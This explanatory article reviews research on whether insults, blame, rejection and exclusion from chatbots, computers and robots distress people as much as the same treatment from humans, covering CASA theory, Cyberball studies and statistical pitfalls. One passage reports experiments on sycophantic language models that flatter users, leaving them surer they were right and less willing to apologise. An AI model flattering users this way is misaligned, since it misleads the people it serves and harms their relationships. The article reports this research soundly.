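# Does hostility from an AI system hurt people as much as hostility from a human?

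## What the question asks and how hurt is measured

Chatbots, robots and automated decision systems sometimes insult, blame, criticise or turn away the people who use them. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction study whether this treatment distresses people as much as the same treatment from a human. Suppose a woman reads "You are too stupid to be worth talking to" in a chat window, once believing that a stranger typed it and once believing that a chatbot produced it. Only the believed source, meaning who or what she thinks is behind the message, has changed. The question is whether the message hurts her less when she believes it came from a chatbot, and if so, by how much.

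Hostility here means words or acts that insult, blame, belittle, threaten, reject or exclude their target, whether or not the source intends anything. The research deals mainly with four forms. An insult attacks a person's worth. Blame or criticism finds fault with something the person did, such as an essay or a failed task. Rejection is an open refusal, as when an employer turns an applicant down. Exclusion means that others carry on without the person, and they need not say anything. The usual laboratory version of exclusion is Cyberball, a computer ball-tossing game in which the other players stop throwing to the participant. Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* that Cyberball players are not told that the others are leaving them out, whereas participants in rejection experiments hear a reason.

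Even a short insult can hurt in more than one way. Struiksma, De Mulder and Van Berkum (2022), in *Do People Get Used to Insulting Language?*, separate the parts of a remark like "you are an idiot". The word "idiot" has an emotional charge that people have learned from its past use. The sentence also describes the listener as an idiot, which may be unpleasant to picture even when it is false. It also expresses the speaker's contempt, and saying it is a social act of attacking somebody. The word and the description stay the same whether the insult comes from a person or an AI, but a listener may or may not attribute the contempt and the attack to a machine. In their experiment, insulting sentences on a screen drew a stronger brain response within a quarter of a second, whether the sentence named the participant or somebody else, and with no real speaker involved. If some of the hurt comes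 from the word itself, that part should be the same for both sources, which should narrow the gap between human and AI insults.

### The same words from two sources

The standard experiment holds the message fixed and varies what participants believe about its sender. Testing the woman in the example with both senders would work poorly, because an insult has less effect on second reading and the repetition reveals the experiment's purpose. Experimenters therefore usually assign different people at random to different sources. They also need a neutral message from each source to separate the effect of hostility from other reactions, since people may find any chat with a bot tedious or any chat with a stranger nerve-racking.

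That makes four groups. The following numbers are invented, and stand for average distress on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Believed source | After a neutral message | After a hostile message | Effect of hostility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Chatbot | 1.9 | 3.4 | 1.5 |

The effect for each source is distress after the hostile message minus distress after the neutral one. The relative effect is the AI effect divided by the human effect, here 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75, so the chatbot's hostility hurts three quarters as much as the human's. A value of 1 means equal hurt, roughly the result expected under the theory that people treat computers as social actors. Comparing only the two hostile groups (3.5 against 3.4) would miss almost all of the difference.

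The matching statistical test is the interaction of source and tone. It asks whether the gap between the two effects, 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5, is larger than chance would readily produce. A gap of zero is the same thing as a relative effect of 1. Papers usually also give a "main effect of source", which averages over hostile and neutral messages and answers a different question. In the table that average is 2.5 for the human and 2.65 for the chatbot, so people come away slightly more distressed by the chatbot overall even though its hostility hurts them less. (The ratio itself needs some care. When the human effect is close to zero, small errors make the ratio jump about wildly.)

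*Does it matter who is rude?* (Ludlage, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, used this four-group design with 104 people. Everyone chatted for about four minutes with the same OpenAI language model, but some were told beforehand that they would be chatting with another participant and others that they would be chatting with a chatbot. The model wrote its replies live, with a different prompt for each group, so the wording was not exactly the same across groups. The rude versions also disagreed with people more, so the effect of their tone is mixed with the effect of what they said.

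A fixed script avoids both problems. In *Apology Isn't Good Enough*, an experiment on anger, 48 students came to the laboratory believing that another participant in a second room would judge an essay they wrote, but no such participant existed. To study the effect of the source, an experimenter can give people the same prepared verdict, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. The label can matter a good deal. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert et al. (2026) found that AI was better than humans at establishing closeness in such interactions only when participants saw it labelled as human.

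### When "no significant difference" means little

Half a point on a five-point scale can be a large or small difference, depending on how much people's scores vary. Researchers therefore divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which measures this variation, and call the result an effect size (Cohen's *d*, or Hedges's *g*, which corrects slightly for small samples). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the standard deviation in the table is one point, the human's hostility has an effect size of 2.0 and the chatbot's 1.5. Hartgerink and colleagues pooled 120 Cyberball studies with 11,869 participants and found that excluded players scored 1.36 standard deviations worse than included ones on the first measure after the game.

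A 95% confidence interval gives a range of values that are plausible given the data. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. With 25 people in each of the four groups, the interval for the half-point gap runs from about −0.3 to 1.3. It includes zero, so the researcher would report that the interaction was not significant. That result doesn't show that the two kinds of insult hurt equally, because with the human effect fixed at 2.0, the interval covers everything from a chatbot insult that hurts about a third as much as a human one to one that hurts 15% more.

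Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains what a claim of equality requires. The researcher first chooses the smallest difference that would matter, then runs two one-sided tests to check whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. A researcher might treat relative effects between 0.8 and 1.2 as equal for practical purposes, which in the example means a gap of at most 0.4 points either way. The experiment would then need roughly 215 people per group, or 860 in all, to have an 80% chance of passing the test when the true gap is zero. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, describes Bayes factors as another option. They compare how well "no effect" and "some effect" account for the data, so they can provide evidence for "no effect", which an ordinary *p*-value never does.

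Interactions are especially easy to miss. Hartgerink and colleagues looked at Cyberball experiments that crossed exclusion with a second variable, the same structure as a test of source and tone. These experiments averaged 110 participants. They calculated that detecting the average interaction on the last measure with the usual 80% chance would take 2,186 participants. With 110, the chance is about 8%.

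### What each measure can miss

Many of these experiments measure hurt with a mood questionnaire. The best known is the PANAS, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule. *Development and Validation of Brief Measures of Positive and Negative Affect* (Watson, Clark and Tellegen, 1988) introduced it to measure good and bad mood as two largely separate dimensions. People rate ten positive and ten negative words from 1 to 5. The negative words are distressed, upset, guilty, scared, hostile, irritable, ashamed, nervous, jittery and afraid. The list doesn't include "angry" or "hurt", though Ludlage's shortened twelve-word version adds "angry". Averaging the ratings also dilutes a narrow reaction. If an insult raises "upset" and "irritable" by two points each and leaves the other eight negative words unchanged, the average negative score rises by only 0.4.

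Need-threat scales come from research on exclusion. They measure belonging, self-esteem, control and the sense of a meaningful existence, with items such as "I felt like an outsider during the Cyberball game", which Iffland, Sansen and colleagues (2014) used in German translation in *Rapid heartbeat, but dry palms*. Some items come close to measuring what happened rather than how players felt about it. One is about whether players felt free to throw the ball as much as they liked, and a player who never got the ball can hardly say yes, even if they didn't mind. The scales also fit insults less well, because a person who is being insulted is not being ignored.

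State self-esteem is how a person values themselves at the moment, rather than their stable self-image. Researchers often measure it with a 20-item scale by Heatherton and Polivy. The scale covers performance, social standing and appearance, according to *Measuring the Impact of Social Media on Young People's Mental Health*. It will miss a person who is furious at an insult but thinks no less of themselves.

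Some people may be embarrassed to say that a chatbot upset them, and bodily measures do not depend on what they are willing to admit. But these measures are harder to interpret. Skin conductance rises with sweating and tracks arousal of any kind. Struiksma and colleagues found that insults raised it no more than compliments did, and in Iffland and colleagues' study of 50 people, it rose as much in included Cyberball players as in excluded ones. Heart rate in that study rose with exclusion and fell with inclusion, but other experiments have found that the heart slows after exclusion. *Investigating Reflexive Responses to Explicit and Implicit Forms of Social Exclusion* describes this conflict. Cortisol, a stress hormone measured in saliva, responds over tens of minutes and can rise or fall. In *Reduced Cortisol Output during Public Speaking Stress in Ostracized Women*, excluded women produced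 less of it during a later stressful speech.

The measures can disagree within one group of people. In *Effects of experimental ostracism on cortisol, autonomic regulation, and affective states* (Goreis, Lozar and colleagues, 2026), two actors included or excluded 50 adolescents, all with a recent history of self-injury, in a live ball game across a table. Excluded adolescents felt far more ignored and scored worse on the needs questionnaire (*g* = −0.91), though its self-esteem part showed no difference. Their ratings of stress and tension did not change relative to the included group. But their heart-rate variability, which tends to drop under stress, fell while that of the included group rose, and their cortisol declined more slowly over the session. A researcher with only the stress ratings would have concluded that exclusion had no effect. The sample was clinical, with no non-clinical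 comparison group, so the measures may agree better in other people. Still, a relative effect is always specific to the measure used, and two measures from the same experiment may give different ratios.

Experimenters also measure how people behave afterwards, such as how much they give to charity, or how loud a noise blast or how much hot sauce they give someone else. Hartgerink and colleagues found smaller effects on such behaviour than on people's feelings. Measuring behaviour has an extra weakness when the hostility comes from a machine, because a person who sees no point in punishing a chatbot may be just as upset as one who punishes a human.

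### Minutes, months and imagined insults

Nearly all these measures cover a very short time. In the pooled Cyberball studies, the last measure was taken on average 4.85 minutes after the game, when the effect had fallen from 1.36 to about 0.76 standard deviations. Some researchers found full recovery within five to ten minutes. Iffland and colleagues still found worse mood among excluded players after 15 minutes, and another team found delayed recovery in socially anxious people at 45 minutes.

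In the model that guides much Cyberball research, helplessness and depression follow only after months or years of exclusion. Hartgerink and colleagues note that nobody could ethically impose this in a laboratory, so evidence on lasting harm has to come from people's real dealings with machines and with each other, where no experimenter randomly assigns whether the hostility comes from a person or a machine. Even if insults from an AI and a human hurt equally after five minutes (a relative effect of 1), they could differ in whether the person still thinks about them a year later.

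Some researchers ask people to imagine hostility instead of exposing them to it. These written vignettes are cheap and harm nobody, but people are bad at predicting their own reactions. Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001), in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, asked 197 women to imagine a job interview in which a man asked them sexually harassing questions. Of these women, 27% expected to feel angry and only 2% afraid. The researchers then staged such interviews with women who thought they were applying for a real job, and the women who were asked the harassing questions reported fear. A vignette about a rude chatbot may mislead in a similar way. It measures how much people think a machine's opinion ought to bother them, and they might not keep believing "it's only a program" when it actually insults them.

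### Deception and the people who see through it

In live experiments, researchers usually mislead participants about the source of the hostility. A script or program plays the human, because real strangers would phrase their insults differently every time and would have to be willing to insult volunteers. To make the deception believable, Iffland and colleagues staged a phone call to announce that the other players were ready, and excluded psychology students as too likely to suspect the deception. Ludlage slowed the model's replies to a human typing speed of about 52 words per minute and showed a typing indicator.

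Even so, in answer to an open question about the chat, 10 of the 44 people in Ludlage's "human" groups questioned, unprompted, whether their partner was human. Others may have had doubts and not mentioned them. Suppose the same share of the human group in the invented example reacts as if to a chatbot. The measured human effect drops from 2.0 to about 1.9, and the relative effect rises from 0.75 to 0.80. If the doubters instead decide that the rudeness is part of the experiment and are not affected by it at all, the human effect drops to about 1.5. Failed deception can therefore make the two sources look equally hurtful, as the theory of computers as social actors predicts, even though the human's hostility hurts more in this example.

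Dropping participants who doubt the cover story brings its own bias, because belief in the story may go together with sensitivity to hostility. In *Impact of social exclusion on salivary progesterone and estradiol in women*, women with borderline personality disorder believed the Cyberball story more than the comparison women did, and also reported more threat to their needs. If an experimenter dropped doubters only from the human group, the people left in it could be more sensitive than those who thought they faced a machine.

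## Why people respond socially to machines

In the early 1990s Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, began repeating social psychology experiments with a computer in place of one of the people. In a talk called *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass (1992) reported that even experienced computer users judged the machines by human rules, such as the rule that praise for others is more believable than praise for oneself. The theory of the same name, usually shortened to CASA, holds that people apply the rules of human interaction to computers that show social cues, often without thinking about it. If the theory is right, an insult from a chatbot should affect people much as an insult from a person does, even when they know they are dealing with a program.

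### From cue to response

According to the theory, people respond socially to a machine when it uses language, takes turns, or fills a role that people normally fill, such as tutor or interviewer. These social cues bring to mind a social script, a routine learned from many similar situations, like ordering a beer in a bar. The person follows the script before considering that no one is there. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, call this response mindless, meaning that people overlook the signs that the computer is not a social being.

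A mindless response differs from anthropomorphism, in which people attribute human traits or feelings to the machine. A user who thinks a chatbot despises them has an obvious reason to be hurt, but under CASA people can respond socially without any such belief. Nass and Moon argue that anthropomorphism cannot explain their results. People may not notice the effect. BYTE, a computer magazine, reported in the 1990s that users had a measurable physical response to undeserved praise from a computer but denied that it mattered to them.

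In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) claimed that people interact with computers and television in fundamentally social ways, that everyone does this, and that thinking about it does not stop them. They gave an evolutionary explanation, arguing that only living creatures behaved socially for nearly all of human history, so the brain never developed an automatic way of treating a talking machine differently.

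CASA does not cover every machine. *Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) describes two conditions. The machine must show enough social cues, though nobody has established how many are enough, and it must seem to be the source of the message rather than a channel for someone else's. A chatbot easily meets both conditions, while a stapler with googly eyes does not. An automated rejection email may not meet the second, because it may look like a message from the employer that was sent by machine.

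People are kinder about a lecture when the lecturer asks for their opinion than when someone else does. The best-known CASA experiment (Nass, Steuer and Tauber, 1994) tested whether they show a computer the same courtesy. According to *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023), a computer taught Stanford students 20 facts about American culture, gave them a 12-question test, told every student that they had answered the same eight questions correctly, and praised its own teaching. The students then rated it on adjectives such as "friendly" and "competent", either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. The average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other.

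The difference was very large, about 1.6 standard deviations, though each group had only ten students. It was also surprising because the program had no face or voice and called itself "this computer", never "I". But the students were being polite to a computer that had done nothing to hurt them, and people can be polite to a machine out of habit without caring how it evaluates them.

### Flattery, praise and blame

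Experiments in which the computer judges the person are closer to the case of hostility. In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked with a computer on a cooperative task and received sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback from it. People in the flattery group knew that the compliments had nothing to do with their performance, but they still reported a better mood, rated their own performance higher and liked the computer more than people who received generic feedback did. They reacted similarly to the people who received sincere praise.

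Nobody in the experiment received criticism, so it doesn't show whether meaningless insults can upset people the way meaningless praise can cheer them up. The effect may not carry over, because people have as much motive to question an insult as they do to enjoy a compliment without asking where it came from. Fogg and Nass also didn't include a human flatterer. They compared their results with earlier findings on flattery between people, and concluded that the general effects can be the same. Each group had only about 14 people, so a comparison of two groups has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is about 1.1 standard deviations or more.

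Mishra studied blame directly, in an experiment that builds on an oddity in how people interpret praise from one another. A teacher who praises a pupil for solving an easy problem seems to have expected little, while one who scolds a pupil for failing a hard problem seems to have expected more. *Criticism or Praise?* (Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf, 2004) describes a study by Meyer and colleagues in which teachers read about pupils who gave the same answers but received different feedback, such as "You have done very well; I'm pleased" or "What have you done! 35 is wrong". The teachers rated pupils praised on easy problems as less able, and pupils blamed on hard problems as more able.

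In *Affective feedback from computers and its Effect on Perceived Ability and Affect* (Mishra, 2006), a computer replaced the human evaluator and praised or criticised people after easy or hard tasks. People responded to the feedback, as CASA predicts, but without the oddity seen with human evaluators. They reacted better to praise than to criticism throughout, even when the praise was for success on an easy task, as Mishra (2024) recalls in *AI's Honey Trap*. Mishra attributes this to people taking the computer's feedback at face value, without asking what it revealed about the evaluator's opinion of them.

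If people take a machine's words at face value, its blame should hurt less than a human's when the human's blame carries contempt. But it could hurt more when the human's blame implies "I know you can do better", because the machine's version lacks that consolation. The relative effect might therefore be below 1 for some criticism and above 1 for other criticism. The evidence for a human–machine difference is indirect, because Mishra tested only computers and compared the results with an experiment on human evaluators that Meyer, Mittag and Engler published in 1986. The two experiments used different participants, 20 years apart, so the evaluator may not be the only reason for the difference.

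Bracken and colleagues had 134 people read trivia on a computer and then answer 30 questions about it. In the praise groups, the computer responded to correct answers with lines like "Wow! You are doing a fine job!" In the criticism groups, it responded to wrong answers with lines close to insults, like "No, what is wrong with you". Some people only read these remarks, and others also heard a voice speak them. Overall, whether the computer praised or criticized people made no significant difference to their motivation, their memory of the trivia or their confidence in their own ability.

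People rated the critical computer as less nice, at 2.61 against 2.99 on a nine-point scale. But they could recognise "what is wrong with you" as unkind without responding to the computer socially. Bracken and colleagues count their results as support for CASA, partly because motivation was higher with written criticism (2.86) than with spoken criticism (2.16). The study had no human critic and didn't measure distress. Since the computer criticised only mistakes, people who made few of them received little criticism.

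There is slight evidence that bad treatment by a computer can affect people's behaviour. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) found that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them than to a different computer, and also reported evidence of retaliation. The retaliation may mean that users were annoyed, or only that they didn't think an unhelpful program was worth the effort.

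### Other explanations

Bracken and colleagues interpret the CASA research as showing that people respond to the computer itself. Alternatively, people who are polite to a computer may be thinking of whoever programmed it. Sundar and Nass (2000) tested this in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction* by giving everyone an identical session with a computer, but telling some people that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. If people think of the programmer anyway, both groups should respond the same way.

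The programmer explanation is harder to apply to today's chatbots, because nobody writes a language model's individual sentences the way someone at a software company wrote each error message in the 1990s. A user can still be angry with the people at the company for releasing a rude chatbot, even though those people didn't personally insult anyone.

People may also react to the words whatever their source, as the experiment by Struiksma and colleagues suggests. The effect of flattery that people knew to be empty fits this explanation. Under both this explanation and CASA, a written insult should hurt about as much from a chatbot as from a human, so finding equal hurt wouldn't show which is right. An experimenter could separate them by showing people the same insult with social cues, such as from a chatbot that has been tutoring them for ten minutes, and without them, such as in a list of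 randomly chosen sentences. If only the words matter, the insult should hurt equally in both cases.

Gambino and colleagues propose that people have learned separate scripts for interacting with machines. When Nass began his research, few people had had anything like a conversation with a computer, so they had only the scripts they used with other people. Since then, people have spent years with voice assistants, chatbots and game characters, and may have learned scripts specific to these machines. They would follow these scripts just as mindlessly, but the scripts may differ from the ones they use with each other. Gambino and colleagues cite studies in which responses changed with experience. Children's social responses to a robot faded over time, while people's trust in a smartphone assistant grew over two months.

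This idea is compatible with almost any reaction to hostility from a machine. Someone who has learned that chatbots talk nonsense may shrug off an insult from one, while someone who has learned that they are always polite may find it more shocking than the same insult from a rude stranger. Until researchers describe what the machine scripts contain, which Gambino and colleagues call the first step, the proposal can explain any difference between the effects of human and machine hostility after the fact. They also mention a simpler reason why some experiments fail to support CASA: participants may have stopped to think, decided that they were dealing with a machine and deliberately treated it as one.

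### Whether the effect still holds

Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2022 at Radboud University in the Netherlands, with 132 people and the original script. The average rating was 5.7 whether people rated the computer on that same computer or on another one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, about −0.38 to 0.31 standard deviations, excludes an effect close to the original 1.6 but does not rule out a small one of 0.2 or 0.3.

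Heyselaar concludes that CASA may apply only while a technology is new, in which case people will stop responding socially to chatbots and robots too. The earlier studies cited for this idea fit it loosely. People responded socially to a lost robot in a 2016 study but not to robots in a 2021 study, and robots hardly became common in those five years. Heyselaar also suggests that people who are used to cloud services may have assumed the two computers shared their data, and so been polite on both. Both groups gave ratings close to those of the polite group in 1994, which fits this explanation. However, people in the Netherlands in 2022 may just rate a tutor more generously than Stanford students did in the 1990s.

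Zhou, Porat and Van Zalk (2024) found more support for the theory in *Humans mindlessly treat AI virtual agents as social beings*. Their 244 participants played Cyberball online with a human player and an AI player, and knew which was which. The human threw the ball fairly in some games and left the AI out in others. Participants who saw the AI left out tended to compensate by throwing it the ball more often, as people do for excluded humans, and they felt more sympathy for it. But they didn't think less of the human who had excluded it, whereas people tend to dislike someone who excludes a human. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the participants mindlessly followed the norm of including others, but did not regard the AI as comparable to a human when they thought about it.

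Here too, the comparison with human victims comes from earlier research. The participants also watched the exclusion rather than suffering it, so the experiment shows concern for a machine, not hurt caused by one. Brogan reports in *Humans protect AI bots from playtime exclusion, finds Imperial study* that the researchers also acknowledge that playing ball with a chatbot or voice assistant may have felt strange, because people normally deal with them through language.

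Younger participants were less likely to include the AI mindlessly. Participants were aged 18 to 62, so people who grew up with computers could have learned separate habits for them. But age was the only participant characteristic that influenced the tendency, and age can reflect many things besides experience with machines. According to Brogan, older participants were more likely to see the treatment as unfair, and they might see unfairness towards a human just as readily. Chiasson (2004) found little evidence of CASA effects in children, who responded positively to the software whether or not it praised them, treated them as teammates or invited politeness.

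Researchers have since run flattery experiments with language models on a much larger scale. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, on models that agree with users too readily. Some participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Others considered prepared dilemmas, which Stanford University (2026) says were based on online posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. People who dealt with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. PsyPost reports that those who dealt with a franker AI admitted fault much more often, and that the effects held after the researchers controlled for age and familiarity with AI.

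So people do take an AI's judgment of their conduct seriously, and familiarity doesn't seem to change that, contrary to what Heyselaar's idea about new technology would suggest. However, this isn't a close test of CASA, because people can find a language model's reasons convincing without treating the model as a person. The experiments also measured whether people changed their minds, and a person can accept an AI's criticism without being hurt by it.

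Direct comparisons with humans give less support to CASA. *One size fits all?*, a robot study from January 2026, adapted a task that measures small acts of consideration for others. People were less considerate towards robots than towards humans, even after the researchers adjusted the task to suit robots. It also cites earlier economic-game experiments in which people cooperated more with humans than with robots.

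### From a social response to an equal one

For hostility, CASA predicts a relative effect near 1. Most of the experiments above can't test this because they included no human for comparison. They show only that people respond to the machine. In the previous section's invented example, a researcher who tested only the chatbot would report a clear social response. The researcher would report much the same thing if the chatbot's hostility had raised distress by 0.5 points, a quarter of the human effect, instead of 1.5.

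Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, note that many CASA studies had no human control group, and that studies with one have tended to find considerably weaker social behaviour towards computers than towards people. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, for example, Shechtman and Horowitz gave participants the same scripted replies in a text conversation. Those who thought the replies came from a person did more to build a relationship with their partner than those who thought they came from a computer.

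Aharoni and Fridlund tested rejection by having 40 students answer ten questions in a mock job interview over an audio link. Every student heard the same recorded voice, distorted so that it could pass for either a human or a computer. The researchers told half the students that the interviewer was a person and half that it was a program. The interviewer then told each student whether they had got the job.

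Students filled the silence after 47% of the questions with the "human" and 28% with the "computer", and they smiled more at the human. The interviewer's identity had no significant effect on the feelings they reported. With both interviewers, rejected students were less excited and enthusiastic than accepted ones. Based on the reported averages, rejection lowered excitement by 1.6 points compared with acceptance when it came from the human and by about 1.3 points when it came from the computer, so the computer's effect was about 0.8 times the human's. But with ten people in each group, the true ratio could easily be half that, or well above 1.

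Sadness and anger, which are closer to hurt, stayed near the bottom of the scale in every group, and rejection did not raise either significantly. Being rejected for a fictitious job seems to have hurt hardly anyone, even when the rejection came from a human, so the experiment can't show whether rejection hurts less from a machine. Many students also doubted the cover story. On a scale from 0 for disbelief to 1 for belief, the computer groups averaged 0.90 and the human groups 0.35. Aharoni and Fridlund reply that the label still changed how people behaved. Even so, the doubts may have made responses to the human and the computer look more alike than they are.

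## Being left out by computers, virtual characters and robots

In Cyberball, a program always controls the other players' throws, whoever the participant thinks is playing. To compare exclusion by people with exclusion by a machine, experimenters can keep the throws the same and change only what participants believe about the other players. Most CASA experiments lacked this human comparison.

### A game of Cyberball

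The participant sits at a computer and reads that the study is about mental visualisation. Two other people have supposedly joined over the internet, and the three will throw a ball to one another on the screen. It doesn't matter who throws or catches, because the players should only use the game to picture each other, the place and the temperature. Williams (2007) explains in *Ostracism* that this story assures people that not getting the ball won't harm their performance.

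When participants receive the ball, they click on one of the two other figures to pass it on. Excluded participants receive it twice near the start, and then the two figures throw only to each other. A game usually lasts 30 to 50 throws, so an excluded participant may watch 40 throws go by without a turn. Included participants get about a third of the throws until the end. Immediately after the game, participants answer a questionnaire about how they felt during it.

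Williams had earlier used a live version, in which the participant waited in a room with two actors. One actor noticed a ball and started a game, and after a few throws both actors stopped throwing to the participant or looking at them. The screen version needs no actors, and its designers wanted it to be less upsetting. Distress increased as people received fewer throws. It was highest among people who caught the ball only twice, lower among those who got one throw in six, and lower still among those who got an equal share.

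### Knowing that it is only a computer

Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004), in *How low can you go?*, looked for a version of a ball-tossing game in which being left out didn't hurt. In their first experiment, some participants thought they were playing with people and others with a computer. Participants reported about as much threat to belonging, control, self-esteem and meaningful existence when the computer left them out as when people did. In the second experiment, Zadro and colleagues also told some participants that the other players, human or computer, were following a script. Exclusion lowered scores on these needs by a similar amount, even though a player following a script isn't showing dislike.

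Taken at face value, this is a relative effect of about 1. But the experiments were small, with 62 and 77 participants according to Hartgerink and colleagues. In the first, exclusion worsened scores on the first measure by 1.63 standard deviations, presumably with human players, and switching between human and computer players changed this effect by 0.11. With 15 or 16 people in each of the four groups, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.1 standard deviations either side of 0.11. (The table labels its uncertainty figures as standard errors, but with groups this small they must be variances.) Exclusion by the computer could therefore have had anywhere from about a third of the human effect to more than one and a half times as much.

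An experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the sources only if the difference is around 1.5 standard deviations, which is nearly as large as the whole effect of being left out. Zadro and colleagues would probably have noticed if exclusion by a computer didn't hurt at all, but they had about a one in three chance of detecting the difference if it hurt half as much as exclusion by people. The second experiment had more people but divided them by source, script and treatment, which left fewer than ten in each combination.

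On the last measure in the first experiment, the effect of exclusion differed between the sources by 1.12 standard deviations, with an interval from about 0.1 to 2.2. Hartgerink and colleagues' table doesn't name the measure, and a single difference may be due to chance. Still, it is a reason to apply "comparable" only to the needs that people reported.

*Social pain by non-social agents* (Jauch, Rudert and Greifeneder, 2022) provides much stronger evidence. It reports four studies with 1,048 people in total and uses three different exclusion procedures, so the result doesn't depend on one game. Bayesian analyses consistently supported the conclusion that the source of the exclusion made no difference to people's needs right afterwards. A Bayes factor can favour no effect over a medium-sized effect without ruling out a small one, but these studies are still the best evidence that being excluded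 by a computer can hurt about as much as being excluded by a human.

Jauch and colleagues also found that exclusion by computers and by humans had similar effects on people's later, more considered reactions and on their punishment of whoever had excluded them. Punishment presumably doesn't bother a computer, so people may punish it out of anger or habit, or because they attribute some human qualities to it. Jauch and colleagues report that anthropomorphism contributes to the similarity. This fits poorly with Nass and Moon's view that people respond socially to computers without attributing human traits to them.

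Learning afterwards that the exclusion was staged doesn't quickly undo its effects either. In *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You*, excluded Cyberball players were in a worse mood than included ones, and a debriefing designed to counteract the experience didn't remove the difference. Several hours after leaving the laboratory, the excluded players still reported more negative effects from the experiment than the included players did. Annoyance about the deception alone can't explain this, because the included players had also learned that the researchers had misled them. However, the players believed during the game that they were playing with humans, and someone who knows from the start that the other players are computer-controlled may recover sooner.

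### Agents and avatars in virtual reality

In virtual reality, the other players have bodies. Researchers call a character an avatar if a person controls it and an agent if a computer does. In *Real-life prosocial behavior decreases after being socially excluded by avatars, not agents*, Kothgassner, Griesinger and colleagues (2017) had 45 students play a virtual version of Cyberball with either avatars or agents. Exclusion by avatars and agents threatened the students' needs equally. Overall, exclusion also made them sadder, angrier and less certain.

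After the game, the researchers observed whether students helped with a task and how far they sat from a person secretly working for the experiment. Excluded students sat further away, whether avatars or agents had left them out. Students excluded by avatars were also sadder and helped less than those included by avatars, but exclusion by agents did not reduce helping. Kothgassner and colleagues suggest that the source of the exclusion matters little to people's first reaction but more to later ones, once they have had time to think about what happened.

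This is weak evidence because the 45 students were split into four groups of about 11. A comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.2 standard deviations or larger, so agents could have reduced helping quite a lot without producing a significant result. Finding a significant drop for avatars but not for agents also doesn't establish that the two drops differ.

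The result also seems to conflict with Jauch and colleagues' finding that the similarity lasts into later reactions. Both could be right, because one team measured whether people punished the computer that excluded them, and the other measured whether they refused to help a bystander who had no part in the exclusion. People might refuse to help a bystander only after concluding that people in general are unkind, and being excluded by a computer gives them no reason to think that. Where the findings do conflict, the study with 1,048 people deserves more weight than the one with 45.

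Kothgassner, Goreis and colleagues (2021), in *Virtual and real-life ostracism and its impact on a subsequent acute stressor*, added exclusion by people in the same room. They assigned 84 women to six groups of about 14. Each woman played face to face, with avatars or with agents, and the other players either included her or left her out. All the women then took the Trier Social Stress Test, in which people give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of judges.

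Exclusion again threatened needs whatever the source. The bodily measures gave a more mixed answer:

| | Excluded face to face | Excluded by avatars | Excluded by agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat to needs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heart and circulation responded during the stress test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Raised cortisol | Yes | Yes | Not reported as raised |

Included women had a weaker cortisol response to the stress test and said they had felt more supported during the game. Part of the difference between excluded and included women may therefore come from inclusion protecting people rather than exclusion harming them. The relative effect uses the included group as a neutral baseline, so if being included by people is more comforting than being included by agents, exclusion by people will look more harmful even when both kinds of exclusion hurt the same.

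The cortisol result is less convincing because it conflicts with the public-speaking experiment described above, in which excluded women produced less cortisol during a stressful speech. Both studies used cortisol to measure how women reacted to a stressor after the exclusion, so it may reflect how exclusion affects people's readiness for stress more than how much the exclusion hurt.

### When the other players are robots

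In *Excluded by Robots* (2021), Erel, Cohen and colleagues built a physical Cyberball game with two robots that look nothing like people. One resembled a desk lamp, and the other was a small ball that rolled on a dome. The participant sat with them at a round table and pressed a button to send a plastic ball to either one. An arm hidden under the table moved the plastic ball with a magnet, while the robots turned to follow it and made throwing and catching gestures.

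Each of the 36 participants played a game of 39 throws lasting about five minutes. The robots threw the ball 4 times to each excluded player, 13 times to each included player and 29 times to each over-included player. The excluded players were in a worse mood than the included ones and reported less belonging, control and meaningful existence. Their self-esteem was not significantly lower.

Erel and colleagues also tested how quickly people recognised words. People usually take longer over unpleasant words than neutral ones, but the delay disappears when the words fit what they are already thinking about. Among the excluded players, the delay disappeared for words such as "invisible", but it remained in the other groups. This makes it less likely that the excluded players only said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

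Eleven of the twelve excluded players described being left out when interviewed. One wondered whether they had done something wrong, and waved at the robots to teach them to take turns. Several were surprised by their own reactions. Another player, after not getting the ball, tried to believe that these were only robots, "but I noticed that I was feeling things". Knowing that the robots were mechanical didn't prevent a reaction, but the study didn't compare them with human players. An animator had designed the robots' movements, including a turn towards the participant as a greeting, so they gave many social cues even without faces.

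A robot can also leave someone out during a shared task. Erel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a robotic arm handed out blocks to two people building a tower together. When it gave one of them more blocks, the pairs built shorter towers, and people were less satisfied with how they worked with their human partner. A machine's favouritism may therefore harm relations between people, which a questionnaire about one's own mood would not measure.

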